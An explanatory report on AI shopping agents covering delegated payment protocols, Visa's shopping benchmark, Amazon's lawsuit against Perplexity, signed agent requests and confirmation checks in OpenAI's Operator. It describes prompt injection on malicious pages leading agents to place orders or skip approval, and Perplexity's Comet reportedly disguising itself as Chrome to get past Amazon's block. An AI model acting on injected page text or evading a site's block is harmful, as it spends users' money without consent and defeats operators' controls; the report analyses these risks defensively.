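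A FIDO Alliance working group wants users to be able to let an agent sign in without giving it their raw credentials, to see what it did, and to revoke its access. It also wants sites to be able to distinguish clearly between actions started by the user and those started by the agent, which they can't do if both arrive in the same session. FIDO Alliance's *Working Groups* describes the task as extending the passkey specifications to cover delegated authority. A second group is working on payments made by agents, starting from designs by Google and Mastercard.

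In principle, a user could approve an instruction with a passkey, and the agent could present the signed instruction to the site. For the washing machine, the instruction might allow the agent to buy one door seal for a named model at up to $40. The shop could check that the owner had approved those limits and refuse an order for two seals. The shop still couldn't tell whether the agent had picked the wrong model number before asking for approval, or whether the owner had read the request before touching the sensor.

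The alliance has published aims and starting designs but is still developing the standards. A finished standard would let a bank recognise an agent and confirm what the customer had allowed it to do, but the bank would still decide whether to let the agent in. Amazon helps lead the group on sign-in but blocks Muse from its own shop.

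## What happens when an agent has to pay?

An agent can enter a card number as easily as an address, and with a stored card it may complete a purchase without human involvement. The usual exception is when the bank that issued the card asks the cardholder to approve the payment. New payment schemes let a user approve a purchase in advance, within limits on price, shop and time. These limits can prevent an agent from overspending but are much less effective at keeping it from buying the wrong thing.

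### An ordinary card purchase

A person buying a television online puts it in the cart, then either enters their card's number, expiry date and security code or selects a card that the shop or browser has already stored. An agent can do either, so this step doesn't need a person once the user has supplied a card.

The shop, or a company that handles its payments, then estimates the risk of fraud. It may consider the device, the network address, the delivery address and the customer's earlier orders. This check is usually automated, and an agent can look suspicious for the same reasons that it fails bot checks. Fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases by agents, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the shop may then decline or cancel the order. The user can lose the television even though the agent did everything correctly.

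Next, the shop may use 3-D Secure, a system that lets the card's bank check who is paying. The shop's payment company sends details of the purchase and the device to the bank. The bank can accept these without involving the cardholder, or it can challenge the cardholder to enter a code or approve the payment in the banking app. This challenge is the main point at which a card payment needs a person.

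American shops can often skip 3-D Secure. In the European Union, banks generally have to apply "strong customer authentication", a form of two-factor authentication, to online payments. The rules also tie each approval to an exact amount and payee, so approving €500 for one shop doesn't cover €900 or a different shop. Banks can exempt payments of up to €30, some low-risk payments, and payments to shops the customer has told them to trust. A television costs far more than €30, so a European buyer should expect a challenge more often than an American one.

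Finally, the bank checks the card and the available funds, and approves or declines the payment. No person takes part in this step.

Subscriptions already let a shop charge a stored card while the customer is away, typically after the customer authenticates once at sign-up. But a subscriber has agreed to a known product at a known price, whereas a shopping agent may still have to choose both.

If a user has stored a card with an American shop, the bank may never contact them about an agent's order. The agent's own confirmation step may then be the only time the user is asked about the purchase.

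### Cards with limits

An agent that knows the user's card number could reveal it to a malicious page, and a thief could then use it anywhere. Payment companies reduce this risk with tokens, the substitute card numbers that phones already use for contactless payments.

OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and launched it on 13 November 2026. Users who have stored a card must still approve each order. The wallet shows the proposed purchase, its cost and the card to be charged, and the user confirms with a check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, and charges the real card linked to it. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card number.

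The user sees the finished order and can catch a wrong model or quantity. But they have to be available, so the agent can't buy a television overnight. OpenAI expects that users will eventually delegate purchases within spending limits, product categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

The tokens work in shops' existing checkouts, but a shop's filters can still block the agent. In its guidance, OpenAI asks shops to set their firewalls to recognise signed requests from agents, and it is working with four fraud-detection firms, as Pogorelec reports. These measures don't help an agent at a shop that has decided to ban it.

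OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. With it, ChatGPT sends the order directly to the shop's systems instead of operating the shop's web page. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI sends the card details and a set of limits to the shop's payment company, which returns a token. OpenAI passes the token to the shop, which uses it to collect the money.

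The limits specify a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time, and the token works only once. If someone tried to use a token for a $550 television to buy a $700 one, or to pay another shop, the payment company should refuse. The limits give strong protection against misuse of the card, but they don't stop an agent from choosing the wrong $550 television.

Few shoppers have used this route so far. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 but soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI's developer documentation describes its payment form inside ChatGPT as a private beta for selected marketplaces. The wallet requires less work from shops because they can keep their existing checkouts.

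In April 2025, Visa announced Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Mastercard Agent Pay, programmes that provide tokens agents can use to pay. That October, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets an agent sign its requests so that a shop can tell it from an impostor. A shop may need that assurance before it lets the agent in, but a genuine agent can still order the wrong product.

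### Signed permission

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, also covers purchases an agent makes while the user is away. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on mandates, which are signed digital records of what the user allows. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend.

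In AP2's *Flow Examples*, if the user is present, the agent assembles a cart and the shop signs the finished order. A consent screen then shows the user the order and the payment, and the user approves both, for example with a fingerprint.

If the user is going away, they approve "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished order and name the agent's cryptographic key so that no other agent can use them. The agent later finds a product, gets a signed order from the shop and signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key. The shop checks the order against the limits on goods, and the payment companies check the payment against the limits on money. Both checks must use ordinary software, not a language model.

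The main advantage of this design is that most of the limits hold even if the agent misbehaves. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes the aim as constraining agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". A malicious page might use prompt injection to make an agent try to spend $2,000, but the payment companies would reject any payment above the user's limit.

The consent step is weaker. The agent drafts the limits that the user approves, so a user who doesn't read them carefully may approve limits based on a misunderstanding. AP2 forbids running the consent screen on a language model, but the screen can be part of the agent's own app, and one company can play every role in the transaction. In one variant, the agent's developer signs the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. The mandate then proves only that the developer vouched for the user's consent, which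 is poor evidence in a dispute between the two.

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shop may also bring the user back if it is unsure that it can meet the request, for example because the user hasn't named a specific product. Any party to the payment can still issue a 3-D Secure challenge. AP2 therefore records the user's permission but doesn't guarantee that the bank will accept that record instead of challenging the user.

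*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agent payments, described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026. The survey rated the Machine Payments Protocol, by Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, as the most mature design it examined. But agents use the protocol mainly to buy data and online services, so it is of little use for buying a television.

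### One television under $600

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy one television for under $600 from a particular shop, and then goes to bed. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has standard limits for most of these instructions. The mandate can set a maximum of $599.99 and name the shop as the only permitted payee, and it can also restrict the card and the date.

"One television" is harder to express. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on an order: a list of permitted shops and a list of acceptable product codes with a quantity for each. It has no standard way to limit the order to "a television", let alone "a television that works with my daughter's games console". The agent can list specific models for the user to approve before going to bed, or it can leave the product open and rely on the limits on price and shop.

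| What the agent tries to buy | Price and shop limits only | Also one item from a list of approved models |
|---|---|---|
| A $650 television from the named shop | Stopped | Stopped |
| A $550 television from another shop | Stopped | Stopped |
| Two $280 televisions in one order | Allowed | Stopped |
| A $550 games console | Allowed | Stopped |
| A listed television that lacks a feature the user needs | Allowed | Allowed |
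| The right television, sent to an old address | Allowed | Allowed |
| The right television for $590, when another shop sells it for $450 | Allowed | Allowed |

The limit on shops also stops the agent from paying a fake shop, as long as the user named a real one. The list of models helps a lot, but only if the list is good. If the agent includes a television that doesn't work with the console and the user approves the list, every check will pass. The user could catch such a mistake by researching each model before approving it, but would then have done much of the shopping.

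The limits can also block a purchase the user would have wanted. The maximum applies to the whole payment, including tax and delivery. A $570 television with 8% sales tax costs $615.60, so the payment company would reject it, even if the user meant the limit to apply to the price before tax.

An agent might also buy the same television twice. AP2 prohibits an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection. A faulty agent might break this rule and order a second set, unless the shop or a payment company also tracks how often the mandate is used. The single-use token in OpenAI's specification avoids this problem.

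Even a simple price limit can fail if two programs interpret its units differently. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the short example below the definition gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one developer writes 60000 to mean $600 and another's program reads it as dollars, the agent is allowed to spend $60,000. A careful developer would catch this in testing, and the protocol is still in development, but the specification should make the units clear.

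AP2 lets developers define new kinds of limit if they specify how to check them. Developers could require a minimum screen size or a 30-day return period if shops published reliable data. A requirement that the user hasn't mentioned is much harder to write a rule for, and the agent can discover it only by asking.

### Visa's shopping benchmark

Visa (2026) tested how well models discover such requirements. In November it published results for 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television, a laptop or a personal care appliance. Each model attempted each task three times, for a total of 990 runs.

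In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026), another AI agent played the shopper. The shopper volunteered some of its requirements, and the model had to ask about the rest. In one task, the model had to find out about the shopper's budget, gaming needs and family videos. A run passed only if the model uncovered every requirement and then made the right decision, which could be to buy nothing if no product was suitable.

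The models passed 57.2% of runs. The best two, from Google and Meta, each passed 82.2%, and the worst passed 28.9%. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2%, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. That comparison is partly circular, because a model had to uncover all the requirements to pass.

The model still made a purchase in 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs. Some of these purchases may have been suitable, since a model could choose a good television and still fail because it hadn't asked enough questions. But a model that buys without knowing what the shopper needs can only choose well by luck. A price limit would stop a mistaken purchase only if the product also cost more than the limit.

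The three attempts at each task also show how consistent the models were. All three passed in 34.2% of cases, where a case is one model working on one task. If every attempt had an independent 57.2% chance of passing, all three would pass in

0.572³ ≈ 0.187

or 18.7% of cases. If each model always passed or always failed a given task, the figure would be 57.2%. The actual result is between the two, so models pass some tasks fairly reliably and fail others repeatedly, but chance also plays a large part.

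Differences in overall ability between models can't account for all of this. Suppose each model were equally likely to pass every task, and the models differed as much as the published range of scores allows. All three attempts would still pass in only about 31% of cases. Individual models must therefore be better at some tasks than at others.

For a user, one successful purchase is encouraging but far from proof that an agent is reliable. Models passed 57.2% of single attempts but passed all three attempts at the same task only 34.2% of the time. A model that passed one attempt therefore had about a 60% chance of passing the other two.

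The benchmark tests product choice but not checkout, so it wouldn't detect the unfinished orders seen in ClawBench. Visa plans to add checkout, payment and order placement. Visa also sells payment services for agents, and its announcement presents Visa Intelligent Commerce as a remedy for consumers' lack of trust. But secure payments would not have fixed the failures on this benchmark, because the models mainly struggled to find out what the shopper wanted.

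### Who bears the loss

Roberts notes that it is still unclear who should pay when an agent makes a rogue purchase. The answer will probably depend on what went wrong.

If the television arrives broken, the agent's involvement shouldn't matter much, because the customer can still ask the shop for a refund or the bank to reverse the charge. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises that users keep their card's protections for "eligible disputes", and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) gives a defective item as an example. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, OpenAI is not the seller, and the shop and its payment company handle refunds and reversed charges.

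American law limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use, such as a thief's purchase, to $50. This protection is much less certain if the user gave the agent the card and the agent made a bad choice.

An unsuitable television is the hardest case for the user, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered and the user allowed the agent to order it. The best remedy is usually to return the television. Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, though they may have to pay for the return. American buyers depend more on the shop's policy. If the shop won't take the television back, the user will probably bear the loss unless the agent's developer has promised to cover it.

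If the agent exceeds its limits, a signed record should help the user. Suppose the mandate allowed $600 and the shop charged $650. The record would show that a company failed to make a required check, and the user could reasonably expect that company to pay. But AP2 provides only the evidence and leaves others to set the rules for deciding disputes.

The same record can count against the user. If the user approved a list containing the wrong model of a product, the shop can show signed evidence that the user allowed the purchase. Before such records existed, the user could argue that the agent had misunderstood. The record makes disputes easier to settle without making the outcome fairer to someone who approved a long list on a small screen.

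PayPal says accountability under AP2 rests with real-world parties "such as the user, merchant or the issuer", not with the agent. An agent can't pay damages, so somebody else has to. PayPal doesn't include the agent's developer in its examples, but AP2's documentation names the developer among the parties who might be accountable.

There is a good case for making developers bear some of the loss, because they can see mistakes across many users and correct them, while an individual user can do little except check each order. The main objection is that a developer can't know what the user left unsaid, and might respond to liability by allowing only small purchases or asking for approval every time. A sensible compromise would hold developers responsible when an agent breaks a clear instruction and users responsible for requirements they never mentioned, though there would still be many disputes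 over which instructions were clear.

### How much agents buy

Agents made less than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to the chief executive of the consultancy Accenture Song, quoted in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026). She thought the share could reach 10% the following year.

The consultancy Bain found in November that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic (Wahba, 2026, *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*). This figure measures visits rather than purchases. An assistant may send a person who then buys the product themselves, and an agent working in the user's own browser may look like an ordinary visitor. But Target's chief executive also said in November that agents were behind only a small amount of sales, so the two agree on the rough scale.

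Some published figures are much larger because they count more kinds of purchase. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) puts "AI-driven commerce" at roughly 3% of American online sales in 2026. Bain forecasts that "agentic commerce" will reach 15% to 25% by 2030, but its definition includes purchases through retailers' own agents and purchases that an agent only initiated or influenced. It could include a purchase that a person paid for by hand after following an agent's recommendation.

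Few people let agents pay, partly because they don't trust them to. In a Visa survey published in September, 72% of American consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle their payments. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, made a similar distinction that month between shopping with AI and letting it pay, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026).

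Limited access is another reason for the low volume of purchases by agents. ChatGPT Wallet opened two weeks before Black Friday, and only to adult American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro with eligible cards, so many people who might have trusted an agent to buy a television couldn't yet have used it. Because agents have bought so little, banks and shops have probably handled few disputes over their purchases, and the rules on who pays remain largely untested.

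## May a website turn away an agent its user has authorised?

An American online shop can usually block an agent, or forbid agents in its terms, even if a customer has asked the agent to shop there. It is less clear whether a developer breaks the law when its agent uses the site anyway. In August 2026 a federal appeals court found that Perplexity, an AI company whose browser shops on Amazon for its users, had probably not broken the main American law against hacking, but the court didn't order Amazon to let the agent in.

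### Who lets agents in

Amazon bars outside agents from its shop. Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026, and Amazon began blocking it twelve days later, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that access by an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

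The word "unauthorized" leaves room for Amazon to approve an agent one day. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) wrote that Amazon invites discussions with AI developers. But International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon wants shoppers to use its own agent. Amazon was also resisting outside agents before Muse. By November 2025 it had added rules against the program that fetches web pages when a ChatGPT user asks a question, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025).

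Walmart, by contrast, announced on 21 October 2026 that customers could send outside agents to its site, according to International Business Times. Each agent would get a separate profile within the customer's account, and the customer would decide how much the agent may spend. Such a profile is close to a delegated credential, and Walmart should be able to tell an agent's orders from the customer's own.

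*Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of many independent merchants, welcomed Muse. Shopify earns money when its merchants make sales, so it has little reason to care whether a person or an agent places the order. Many merchants may feel the same way. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes a consultant who found in 2025 that almost all the merchants his firm spoke to were keen to deal with agents, although merchants who talk to consultants about agents may be keener than most.

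These companies have announced their policies, as have the banks and American Express, but the blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak are known only from users' reports.

### What Amazon objects to

Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. It also says that Muse scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta says that Muse can use people's passwords and payment methods from secure storage, but "has no visibility into" them.

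TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) describes these accounts as partly contradictory, but both could be accurate. Meta can store a password without showing it to the model, but Amazon and its customers still have to trust Meta to store it securely.

Amazon raised similar concerns about Comet, Perplexity's browser. Kaba cites published reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing, and objects that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them secure. If an attacker misuses a customer's account, the shop may have to deal with fraudulent orders and disputes over who pays for them.

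An agent can also create disputes even when no attacker is involved. In 2024 Perplexity placed orders for its customers through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon objected that these customers could have trouble returning products, since the orders weren't in their accounts.

Some of Amazon's other complaints are about how well Comet shops. Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, according to Kaba, and it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. These are real drawbacks, but they mainly affect customers who chose to use Comet and can stop using it.

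Advertising is a more obvious business concern. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and an agent that goes straight to a product may never show its user the sponsored ones. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity describes a narrower problem. Advertisers pay to show their ads to people, so Amazon has to detect agents' visits and exclude them from the bill. This would be easy if agents identified themselves, so the work of filtering is a reason to require identification rather than to ban agents.

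If an agent were secure and open about being an agent, the safety concerns about passwords, prompt injection and hidden agents would mostly disappear. Websites would still have business reasons to object, because they could lose advertising and direct contact with customers. Amazon's demand that outside apps "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate" would also remain, because Amazon wants to be able to refuse even a safe agent.

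A shop is ordinarily free to turn away a user's agent, but customers' safety is a poor justification for doing so. Separate profiles and spending limits, as at Walmart, could reduce much of the risk without a ban. Amazon could fairly reply that it can inspect its own agent much more closely than it can Meta's.

### What a customer's permission covers

Perplexity argues that its agent only does what the customer could do in person. It compares the agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details at checkout. In a blog post titled "Bullying is Not Innovation", Perplexity accused Amazon of trying to eliminate users' rights to sell more ads.

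Comparing an agent to a browser works well for reading, because customers are entitled to look at their own orders and can reasonably use software to do so. The comparison works less well for buying, because Safari fills in a form for a product the shopper has already chosen, whereas an agent may also choose the product.

A customer's permission also has limits. A gym, for example, can turn away someone who has borrowed a friend's membership card. Amazon instead compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part. Meta resembles a delivery company in running one service for many shoppers. But a delivery app presents the restaurant's menu as part of its own service, while a personal agent orders from the customer's account in the customer's name.

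Customers have the strongest argument for using an agent when they can't take their business elsewhere. An agent that can't buy a kettle from one shop can buy it from another, but only the original shop can refund an earlier order or cancel a subscription. Shops therefore have a better case for blocking agents from the checkout than from the returns page.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity launched Comet, an ordinary web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant, in July 2025. Browsers send each site a short label, called a user-agent string, that names the software making the request. Amazon says Comet used the same label as Google's Chrome, so its agent looked like a human shopper. Amazon put up a barrier on 19 August, and says Perplexity released within 24 hours a version of Comet that regained access. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed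 the label after Amazon first blocked the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. In its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon argues that Perplexity's trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick". According to PPC Land, Amazon put its losses at well over $260,000. Amazon's advertising business brings in about that much every two minutes, so the losses probably matter less to Amazon than control over future agents.

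The suit relies on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1984 to combat hacking, and on a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon has to show that Perplexity

- intentionally accessed a computer,
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond the access it was allowed,
- obtained information by doing so,
- obtained it from a "protected computer", a term that covers computers used in interstate commerce, and
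- caused at least $5,000 of losses within a year.

The same law defines crimes. If a court reads it broadly in a dispute between two companies, prosecutors can use the broader reading too.

Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. She relied on Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which Facebook users had agreed to let Power Ventures send messages through their accounts. The appeals court held the company liable because it continued after Facebook had told it to stop.

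Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data they had collected. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

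### The August ruling

On 4 August three appeals judges set the injunction aside. Judge Milan Smith wrote their opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), which depends on the meaning of "accessed". Comet runs on the user's computer, which exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but those servers don't contact Amazon's directly. Smith concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

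Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the Assistant, which acts with far more independence than an ordinary browser. Smith didn't find this unreasonable, but courts resolve real ambiguities in a criminal law in favour of the accused. He also noted that if Perplexity were guilty of unauthorised access, its users could be guilty of helping it. He thought it unlikely that Congress meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

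The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief in the case, points out that journalists and researchers study online platforms with tools that often work through volunteers' accounts. A broad reading of the law could make those tools illegal too. This is a good argument against treating agents as hackers, but it doesn't show that anyone has a right to access a website.

The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that the expert had been unable to reproduce the risks fully, and that it had since fixed them. The ruling therefore shows that Amazon had weak evidence about Comet on its own site, but it reveals little about whether shopping agents are safe in general.

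### What the courts have not decided

The judges ruled only on the question of "access", so they did not decide whether Amazon's refusal overrides a customer's permission. They also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds. In a footnote, they said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the ruling potentially gives AI developers "a measure of protection". That protection is most likely to apply to agents built like Comet. Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so Meta's own computers contact the shop. A court could therefore decide that Meta accesses Amazon even though Perplexity does not. Meta could reply that the user still directs the visit and is only borrowing a computer.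 The customer's request might be identical in both cases, so it would be odd for the legality of a purchase to depend on where the browser runs.

On 18 August Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw, and the court refused on 10 September. The ruling means that no court order currently forbids Perplexity from shopping on Amazon for its users. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) describes it as allowing Perplexity to do so, but Amazon itself can still try to block Comet.

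Amazon's amended complaint, filed on 21 September, accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling applies only to the facts then before the judges, so if Amazon proves that some of those facts were wrong, it may be able to reopen the question of access. Constantin writes that Amazon is now relying on contract law instead of hacking law.

A contract claim has its own difficulty, because the people who clearly agreed to Amazon's conditions are its customers. Amazon could close their accounts, but it presumably wants to keep their business. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity was also bound by the conditions or wrongfully led customers to break them.

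### How an agent can sign its requests

A user-agent string is a poor form of identification because any program can copy it. Web Bot Auth, a method that engineers have been developing through the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, uses cryptographic signatures instead. If a web agent used it at the washing machine owner's parts shop, it would work like this:

1. The agent's developer creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
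2. When the agent requests a page, its software writes a short text that includes the shop's domain name, the current time and an expiry time. It uses the private key to calculate a signature for that text.
3. The software sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers and the address of the public key.
4. The shop, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature and the expiry time.
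5. The shop applies its own policy to that developer's agents, which may be to admit them, limit them or block them.

An impostor can claim to be the same agent but can't produce a valid signature without the private key. A signature copied from a request to one shop won't work at another, because the signed text names the first shop. A request copied and resent to the same shop could be accepted until it expires, unless the shop rejects repeats.

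Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same kind of signature, but also covers the page's address and a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. A signature made for browsing door seals therefore can't be reused to pay for one. The agent can also send signed information that helps the shop recognise a returning customer.

Signing is easiest for agents that run on their developer's servers. If an agent runs on the user's computer, the developer can't safely put its private key there, because anyone who installed the agent could try to extract it. The developer would have to sign each request remotely or give each copy of the agent its own key.

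| What the shop may want to know | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| Whose agent is this? | Someone with the developer's private key signed the request recently |
| Does the developer behave well? | Nothing |
| Did one of the shop's customers send the agent? | Nothing, unless the developer also vouches for the customer |
| Does the customer want this order? | Nothing |
| Has a malicious page misled the agent? | Nothing, because a misled agent signs its requests as usual |

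A signature is still useful, because a shop that knows which developer's agent is visiting can complain to that developer, or block that one agent without blocking everyone who looks similar. To find out which customer sent the agent and what they allowed it to buy, the shop also needs a login and a record of permission, such as the signed limits in the payment schemes.

### Cloudflare's category for agents

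Cloudflare now lets all its customers, including those on its free plan, set separate rules for agents, search engines and programs that collect training data for AI models. A shop that objects to AI companies copying its pages no longer has to shut out its customers' agents.

The agent category is still broad. Lee and Becker include both programs that fetch a page to answer a chatbot user's question and agents that operate a browser. A shop might welcome an agent that could buy something but object to a chatbot that summarises its reviews and sends no visitors. Cloudflare's separate category for checkout actions could in principle let a site allow agents to browse but not buy, although it isn't one of the three simple settings available to every customer.

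Cloudflare also has a "Verified" status for automated visitors whose operators represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. Verified visitors used to get in by default. Since July 2026 the status has only made them eligible for access, and a site that blocks agents also blocks verified ones.

Verification is harder when one company's platform runs agents for thousands of others. A shop may trust the payments company Stripe, for example, without trusting everyone who builds something with Stripe's tools. Lee and Becker propose that each request also name the party behind it, so that a site can still apply its rule for that party when the request comes through an intermediary. The site would still have to trust the intermediary to give the right name.

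Lee and Becker want a web where being honest "earns you more access, not less". Developers may doubt that honesty will earn them more access, because in the dispute over Comet, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant straight away if it had identified itself. Developers have a better reason to be open with Walmart, whose policy lets agents make purchases if they follow the rules.

Even so, disguising an agent is a bad response to a ban, including one that a shop imposes to protect its advertising. A disguise makes it harder for the shop to notice when an attacker has taken control of the agent. A developer that thinks a ban is unfair can argue against it openly, in court or to a competition regulator.

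## How do developers keep a person in charge of consequential steps?

Most web agents ask the user for approval before making a purchase or sending a message. Some also return control of the browser to the user for entering passwords, pause when the user looks away from a sensitive site, or refuse certain tasks. In OpenAI's tests of July 2025, ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before every financial transaction and before about nine in ten risky actions. But a request for approval only helps if the user reads it. Malicious pages also still mislead agents too often for developers to rely on the model's judgement alone.

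### After the agent has passed every outside check

If an agent has signed in to a shop that stores its user's card, a prompt injection on a malicious page could mislead it into placing an order. Neither the login nor a signed request can stop the agent at this point, and if the card is American, the bank may not ask the user to approve the payment. The agent's own confirmation step may then be the last chance for a person to stop the order.

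If the model decides when to ask for the user's approval, text that misleads it about an order could also convince it that it needn't ask. Software outside the model is harder to mislead in this way, so it can enforce the step more reliably. For example, OpenAI requires a security check for every ChatGPT Wallet purchase, whatever the model has concluded. However, the wallet protects only payments made through it. If the shop already has the user's card on file, protection depends on the agent's other checks.

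Access controls can also limit the damage in advance. An agent that isn't signed in to its user's email can't reveal what is in it. Limits like this, or a read-only bank credential, hold even when the model is completely fooled. That makes them a better defence than training the model to be suspicious, although they also reduce what the agent can do for its user.

### The checks in Operator

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes early versions of most of the checks that agents use now. Operator was a browser agent that OpenAI released as a research preview in January 2025. OpenAI planned for three sources of harm: harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and websites meant to mislead the model.

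Confirmation steps were the main protection against mistakes. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces Operator's instructions. Under these instructions, the model had to ask the user before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or a message, but was not to ask before adding items to a cart. That exception is sensible because a user can easily empty a cart and would soon tire of approving every click.

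According to *OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, a copy of the same instructions, the model was to request passwords and card numbers only when absolutely necessary, and then have the user type them in "takeover mode". If a site was unavailable, the model had to tell the user instead of retrying. GLM-5 would have handled Zillow's bot check much better under a rule like this second one.

On sites where mistakes could be serious, such as email services, Operator used "watch mode", which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode checks that someone is there, but not that they are following what the agent does.

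Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transactions and buying or selling shares, and OpenAI blocked it from certain websites. A monitor checked for prompt injection. According to OpenAI's system card for a later version of Operator, the monitor examined the current screenshot and paused the agent if it found suspicious activity. When OpenAI learns of a new attack, it can update such monitors faster than it can retrain a model.

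### What the agents of 2026 do

Watch mode suits an agent whose user is watching. Dots are meant to keep working when nobody is, so OpenAI has users make more of their decisions at the start. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a Dot may do on its own and can set preferences through "Custom Rules". OpenAI also runs a separate check before a Dot acts. ChatGPT Wallet still requires the user to approve each purchase, at least until OpenAI allows more delegation.

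Google's auto browse may hand the last step of a payment back to the user. Meta says it hides stored passwords from Muse. Anthropic's separate browser starts without the user's logins by default.

These designs protect against different things. Hiding a password from the model prevents the model from revealing it, but gives the user no control over what the agent orders. A separate browser limits which accounts a misled agent can reach, and a confirmation step lets the user approve or reject one action. Secure password storage is the easier part of the problem, but an agent that buys things needs all three protections.

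### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI first measured how much Operator needed the checks by giving a version without safeguards 100 requests resembling everyday use, such as making purchases and managing email. The agent made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which the user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, and included emailing the wrong person, ordering the wrong food and setting a medication reminder for the wrong date.

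OpenAI then tested the finished agent on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, it asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. It also refused 94% of a separate set of tasks that it was supposed to refuse, such as bank transactions.

ChatGPT Agent replaced Operator's single browser with a wider set of tools in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked the user for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, compared with 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. These figures are too close to show any progress. OpenAI says the 91.0% is an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

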